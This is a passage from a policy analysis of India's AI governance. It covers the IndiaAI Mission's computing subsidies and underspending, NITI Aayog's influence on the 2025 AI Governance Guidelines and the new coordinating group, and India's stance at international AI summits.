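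Renting let MeitY offer thousands of chips without first building a data centre, and the companies are left with the hardware when it goes out of date. But the companies will stay in the scheme only if they have enough customers. MeitY is also buying its own system, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (roughly a billion billion calculations a second), for a government data centre in Delhi. It had placed the order by August 2026, more than six years after the AIRAWAT paper.

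### How much credit does the 2018 strategy deserve?

The committee states in its report that AI became a national priority with the 2018 strategy. This is the clearest official credit that NITI Aayog has received for its AI work, but there is little evidence behind it. The sentence appears in an introduction made up largely of forecasts and favourable rankings. The committee is more careful in its findings, where it attributes its description of the strategy to MeitY and says only that the Cabinet approved the mission "subsequently".

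When the committee asked which sectors AI would affect most, MeitY listed the five from the strategy and said it had launched an Innovation Challenge in August 2024 to develop uses in such areas. But only two of the challenge's themes, agriculture and healthcare, were among those five sectors. The others were governance, climate and disaster management, and technology for people with learning disabilities. The last partly fills a gap that the Centre for Internet and Society found in the strategy in 2018.

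The slogan "AI for All" has lasted better than the plan. MeitY told the committee that the idea is at the "very core" of India's approach, though in another answer it linked the idea to the prime minister's vision of wider access to technology.

Other bodies could also be credited with shaping the mission's design. A commerce ministry task force had recommended a national AI mission before the strategy came out. According to Analytics India Magazine, MeitY's four committees were due to report by the end of April 2018, more than a month before NITI Aayog published the strategy. Their subjects fit several parts of the mission at least as well as the strategy does. In one answer, MeitY said a group of committees had "closely followed" the strategy, but if it meant these four, it had the order wrong. The 2023 expert group has the strongest claim to credit, since it reported to the ministry that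 designed the mission, five months before the Cabinet approved it.

The strongest evidence that NITI Aayog influenced the IndiaAI Mission is in computing. In 2019 it asked the Cabinet to fund a shared computing platform, when MeitY's rival plan apparently had none, and computing became the largest item in the mission's budget. But the strategy may have made little difference even there, because by 2023 anyone planning a national AI programme would have known that Indian start-ups and universities could not afford enough chips.

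### Delivery by late 2026

The mission has far exceeded its GPU target. The Cabinet planned for 10,000, and by the end of 2025 the companies had made about 38,000 available. In February 2026 the government promised another 20,000 within weeks. In October officials described a new bidding round for 10,000.

Those totals count all the chips on offer, including unused ones. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government therefore plans to let the suppliers sell GPU time abroad at commercial rates. In the new round, it will also buy five years of GPU time and pass it on to users as they apply, which moves the risk of low demand from the companies to the taxpayer.

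Use of the mission's subsidised computing is growing. It had approved 190 projects by March 2026, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026), and 237 by August. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the 237 projects were allowed to use 9.3 million GPU hours, which is enough to run 38,000 GPUs for only about ten days, though the figure probably leaves out the companies building large models. At the average bid price, those hours would cost about Rs 107 crore, and MeitY had already allocated about ten times as much in subsidies.

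Those companies receive over 85% of the subsidy of about Rs 1,100 crore, according to *India AI Mission*, a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. MeitY has selected 20 model proposals. One of the companies, Sarvam AI, has launched a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which meets the mission's target of 100 billion.

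Progress elsewhere is mixed:

- **Applications:** The target was 25 projects. By August 2026, public bodies were using 20 AI tools that had come out of the mission's competitions.
- **Datasets:** AIKosh grew from about 300 datasets at its launch in March 2025 to more than 10,000 by February 2026, though a count of datasets reveals little about their quality.
- **Skills:** The mission had awarded just over 200 fellowships by July 2025. The government later raised the target to 13,500.
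- **Start-up finance:** The mission is supposed to finance 1,050 start-ups. The government's summary of December 2025 mentions only a programme to help ten of them expand into Europe.

Sahdev argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), a newspaper column, that the mission should spend more on data, because computing gets cheaper every year without state help, while data in India's many languages will not become available so easily. The committee described access to data as the most significant barrier to AI in India, which gives the argument some support, yet the mission budgets 23 times as much for computing as for data. The budget comparison is a little unfair, because sharing existing government data costs much less than renting chips and Bhashini collects language data separately. Cheaper chips in five years would also be of little use to a company that needs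 to train a model now.

The mission has spent far less than planned. It spent Rs 19 crore in 2024-25, its first full year. The government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for 2025-26, later cut to Rs 800 crore, and Rs 1,000 crore for 2026-27, according to a table from PRS Legislative Research. Even if MeitY spends all of that, the mission will have used about Rs 1,820 crore after three of its five years, or less than 18% of the total. These figures also mean that some of the Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidies that Takshashila describes as disbursed must have been promised but not yet paid by March 2026.

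Commentators disagree about what the cuts mean. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026), Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the AI company CoRover, notes that Rs 1,000 crore is a quarter more than the Rs 800 crore he says the mission spent the year before. Rohit Kumar of the consulting firm The Quantum Hub thinks the programme has lost momentum at a critical stage. Kumar's view is more convincing, because Rs 800 crore was the revised budget, and MeitY had spent only 32% of it when the parliamentary committee examined the accounts in early 2026, according to *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays in MeitY's AI and semiconductor*.

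The committee was also concerned that MeitY had failed to persuade the finance ministry to give it enough money, ThePrint reported. MeitY had asked for Rs 28,169 crore for all its work in 2026-27 and received Rs 21,632 crore, according to Business Standard. In 2019, by contrast, the finance ministry's committee had cleared the money for NITI Aayog's programme, but no one had settled who would run it.

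## What became of its principles in India's AI guidelines and in its positions abroad?

NITI Aayog's principles shaped a draft governance report that a MeitY subcommittee published in January 2025, but a second committee replaced them that November with principles from the Reserve Bank of India. The final guidelines still share much of NITI Aayog's method, such as leaving enforcement to existing regulators, but drop its appeal to the Constitution and its compulsory rules for high-risk AI. Abroad, India has argued for inclusion and shared computing power, both themes of the 2018 strategy, but the link to NITI Aayog is much harder to document.

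### The January 2025 draft

In November 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under Ajay Sood, its principal scientific adviser, and a subcommittee to propose how India should govern AI. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras research centre CeRAI, chaired the subcommittee. Some of CeRAI's staff had contributed to NITI Aayog's 2021 papers.

The subcommittee proposed eight principles, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary by the US-India business group USISPF. Internet Governance Project's *India's report on AI governance guidelines development* (2025) explains that the subcommittee wanted its recommendations to fit those of NITI Aayog, the software industry association NASSCOM and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that published AI principles in 2019. The Internet Freedom Foundation wrote in The Wire's *Green Light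 for AI, Orange for Rights* that the subcommittee also mentioned NITI Aayog's use of constitutional morality.

One proposal was a national database of AI incidents, which would record harm that AI systems had caused in India. NITI Aayog had made a similar recommendation in 2021, according to SFIT Library's *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025), a reposted news report. The Centre for Internet and Society objected that such a database only records harm after it happens, and wanted risk assessments before deployment as well. Satish and Syal had also recommended assessing risks before deployment, through supervised trials.

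### The seven sutras

MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft and appointed a new drafting committee in July 2025, again under Ravindran. MeitY published the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. The committee adapted the guidelines' seven "sutras" (a Sanskrit word for threads or short rules) from a Reserve Bank committee's August report on AI in finance. Four people sat on both committees: Ravindran, Abhishek Singh of MeitY, the lawyer Rahul Matthan, and Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog. This overlap probably explains why principles for finance became the basis of national policy.

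| NITI Aayog, February 2021 | Draft, January 2025 | Final guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Safety, reliability and robustness | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and Equity |
| Privacy and security | Privacy and security | No separate sutra |
| Transparency | Transparency | Understandable by Design |
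| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Positive human values | Human-centred values and "do no harm" | People First |
| None | Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Innovation over Restraint |
| None | Digital-by-design governance | No separate sutra |
| None | None | Trust is the Foundation |

The sources that each committee named are better evidence of influence than similar headings, because most lists of AI principles overlap. Microsoft, which had enabled legal advice on NITI Aayog's principles, had already published its own under headings such as "privacy and security", "inclusiveness" and "accountability". In January, the subcommittee named NITI Aayog's Responsible AI work. In November, the drafting committee credited the Reserve Bank and did not name Roy. Its 51 endnotes include only one NITI Aayog paper, a 2020 proposal for sharing personal data by consent.

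A news report carried by LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), concluded that the final text "strips away much of the previous work" by NITI Aayog and the OECD. This is true of the sources the text acknowledges, but it overstates the change in substance. The drafting committee kept the incident database. It also kept four ideas that Satish and Syal had recommended in 2021: safeguards that grow with risk, enforcement by sector regulators, sandboxes, and a body of outside experts. None of these was unique to NITI Aayog, so their survival is better evidence of agreement than of influence.

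The losses are easier to identify. Privacy is no longer a separate principle, although the committee lists it among the voluntary measures for companies and relies on the 2023 data protection Act for the rest. The Constitution is now just one item in a list of existing laws. NITI Aayog had named the grounds on which an AI system must not discriminate, including religion, caste and sex, so an auditor could test a system against each. The equivalent sutra calls for outcomes that are fair to everyone, "including those from marginalised communities", which gives an auditor a much less specific standard to test against.

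The most contested addition is Innovation over Restraint, the rule that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read literally, it applies only when other considerations are equal, but the Internet Freedom Foundation argues that it creates a presumption in favour of deployment whenever a regulator is uncertain, as regulators usually are about a new technology. The committee also advises regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, which supports the Foundation's reading. NITI Aayog's approach was more cautious because it put risk assessment first.

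### People and credit

Two NITI Aayog fellows, Ghosh and the technology lawyer Amlan Mohanty, sat on the drafting committee. Neither is named as an author on the strategy or the 2021 papers. Ravindran has a stronger link to the earlier papers through his research centre.

"AI for All" also survives in the guidelines, but Sood's preface credits the vision to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Three years earlier, NITI Aayog had credited the phrase to its own 2018 strategy. In February 2026, however, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still described NITI Aayog as the "anchor institution" for developing the 2018 strategy.

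The committee also recommended incentives for companies and public bodies to contribute data to existing platforms, including the National Data and Analytics Platform, NITI Aayog's portal for government data. The portal falls under data management, a subject Roy kept after losing responsibility for AI.

### A governance group instead of an AI law

The drafting committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. In April 2023 the government had told Parliament that it was not considering one, but at about the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

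The committee's main reason was that existing laws cover many of the harms. For example, someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. For a biased recruitment tool, MeitY's guidelines list four statutes, on disability, transgender people, wages, and crimes against Dalits and Adivasis. None would help an applicant whom a private employer's software rejected because of religion, a ground that NITI Aayog's third principle names.

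The committee accepted that the law had gaps and recommended a review followed by targeted amendments. It gave the example of India's ban on prenatal sex selection, which Parliament passed before AI could read medical scans. The law therefore did not anticipate that a model analysing radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. Another gap concerns online platforms' legal immunity for what their users post. This immunity depends on the platform not selecting or modifying the content, so it probably does not protect a company whose AI system generates the content.

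The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate all this. The principal scientific adviser would chair it, and its members would come from five government ministries and departments, the main regulators and NITI Aayog. The group would set overall policy, look for gaps in the law and issue guidelines, while regulators such as the Reserve Bank would continue to enforce the rules in their own sectors. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards.

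NITI Aayog's proposed Council for Ethics and Technology would have been independent, with seats for social scientists and civil society. In the 2025 plan, officials and regulators make policy and experts advise them. The suggested expertise covers technology, law, public administration and national security, but no seats are reserved for civil society or people affected by AI systems.

### The dispute over voluntary rules

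S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, described the policy as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *India's new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing*. Ravindran said the committee had chosen the word "guidelines" so that people would not see the document as throttling AI adoption.

The committee argued for voluntary measures partly because companies can adopt codes and standards quickly, and their experience then gives regulators evidence for binding rules later. It suggested encouraging firms to adopt safeguards by offering access to sandboxes, government certification, technical help and venture capital. It expected public reports, outside audits, competitors and parliamentary hearings to put pressure on firms that did not adopt them. It accepted that high-risk uses, such as those in health or finance, may need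 more than voluntary measures, and that some voluntary measures should eventually become compulsory.

The Internet Freedom Foundation replied that self-regulation in fast-moving, profitable industries tends to delay accountability. It warned that people who depend on the state for essential services could become test subjects, much as the Centre for Internet and Society had said of the "garage" idea in 2018. The foundation wanted a public register of algorithms used in welfare and policing, and a right to deal with a human when seeking an essential service, but the committee recommended neither.

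The foundation's argument is stronger where the state itself uses AI. A bank that publishes a bad audit may lose customers, but people cannot switch to another police force, and a family that needs subsidised food cannot choose another supplier. On government use, the guidelines are weaker than the 2021 paper. Satish and Syal wanted to make responsible practices compulsory for any AI system that a public body buys, whereas the drafting committee recommended training the officials who buy them.

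For private companies the dispute is more evenly balanced, and depends on whether MeitY ever makes the voluntary measures compulsory. The foundation wrote that MeitY would consider doing so if they proved inadequate within 9 to 12 months. The committee said only that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for compliance within that time, and set no date for binding rules. Some recommendations sound compulsory, such as one to "mandate" ways for people to complain about AI systems. But Matthan (2025) pointed out in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the whole document consists of recommendations that the government still has to act on.

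### What the government had set up by late 2026

MeitY created the coordinating body in April 2026 under a new name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. It is India's first formal, top-level body for coordinating AI policy between ministries, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In 2019, NITI Aayog and MeitY needed a special panel to handle their dispute because no such body existed.

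The group differs from the committee's proposal in two ways. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it instead of the principal scientific adviser, and Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists no regulators among its members. The members are two ministers, the government's scientific and economic advisers, four senior civil servants, a national security representative and NITI Aayog's chief executive. Regulators will therefore have to enforce a policy they have no vote on. The Internet Freedom Foundation had complained in 2025 that all the new bodies would sit within MeitY's orbit. That was an exaggeration when the principal scientific adviser was supposed to chair the group, but it fairly describes the group MeitY created.

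The expert committee followed within days. MeitY drew the committee's members from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The AI Safety Institute was already running when the guidelines came out.

The government has also made binding rules on AI when it considered a problem urgent. In early 2026 it amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to cover deepfakes and other AI-generated content, and shortened the deadlines for taking down harmful material. This was in line with the drafting committee's preference for using existing laws. In September 2026, *The door is open* (2026), a commentary in the Hindustan Times, still urged India to use legislation to shape AI safety.

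### India's positions abroad

Indian ministers still want to supply AI to other developing countries, as the 2018 strategy proposed, but they have also asked for wider access to the computing power and data that a few foreign companies control. The strategy proposed less to widen such access, because AIRAWAT was for Indian users and the "CERN for AI" was for joint research.

India was a founding member of GPAI in June 2020. The government's announcement mentioned the national AI strategy alongside MeitY's new AI portal, a rare direct link between NITI Aayog's work and India's AI diplomacy. India hosted GPAI's summit in New Delhi in December 2023 and was due to be its lead chair in 2024. In their summit declaration, the members called for fair access to computing and datasets for AI research, sought to bring in more low- and middle-income countries, and made sustainable agriculture a new priority.

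Agriculture was one of the five sectors in the 2018 strategy, and it was probably included in the declaration because India wanted it. That does not show that the idea came from NITI Aayog, since more than two-fifths of Indian workers are in farming and any Indian government would have had reason to ask for it. In July 2024, again in New Delhi, GPAI's members agreed to combine GPAI with the OECD's work on AI and to give countries outside the OECD, including India, equal standing.

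The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had a narrower focus, mainly the dangers of the most advanced models. India signed the declaration, which also included a passage on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build their own capacity. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior IT minister, told the summit that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation with social media and should not do the same with AI. Two years later, MeitY adopted the principle "Innovation over Restraint". India also joined the ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024, which placed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Many governments signed both texts, so neither can be credited to India or, more specifically, to NITI Aayog.

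India had more control over the agenda in Paris in February 2025, where it co-chaired the summit with France. Abhishek Singh and the French diplomat Henri Verdier led the working group on governance. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups over seven months. Modi told the summit that governance also meant access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money were scarcest. These shortages resemble the barriers listed in the 2018 strategy, which included expertise, data and cost. But Modi named India's 2023 G20 presidency as the precedent, when the leaders' declaration referred to using AI "for good and for all".

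Another likely source is India's digital public infrastructure, shared systems such as Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, and UPI, the instant payment network. The drafting committee argued that countries in the Global South could use similar systems to spread AI affordably, and that India's approach to governance could benefit them too. This resembles the "garage", but in 2018 India was proposing to build and test, and now it has something finished to offer. The committee cited a Carnegie India paper and a statement of principles by the Quad, India's diplomatic partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. Committee member Sharad Sharma co-founded iSPIRT, a volunteer group that helped design parts of the infrastructure. The documented influence here therefore comes from the people who built and promoted those systems.

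India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In a paper that month, PIB defined the "democratisation" of AI as access to its building blocks, including computing power, datasets and models, and to finished applications. The 2018 strategy had proposed AIRAWAT and the data marketplace for much the same reason, but by 2026 MeitY had put the policy PIB described into practice through the IndiaAI Mission. PIB's paper does cite NITI Aayog, but for *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, published in October 2025, after Roy had lost the AI brief. In July, India took the theme of capacity in developing countries to the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, as IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports.
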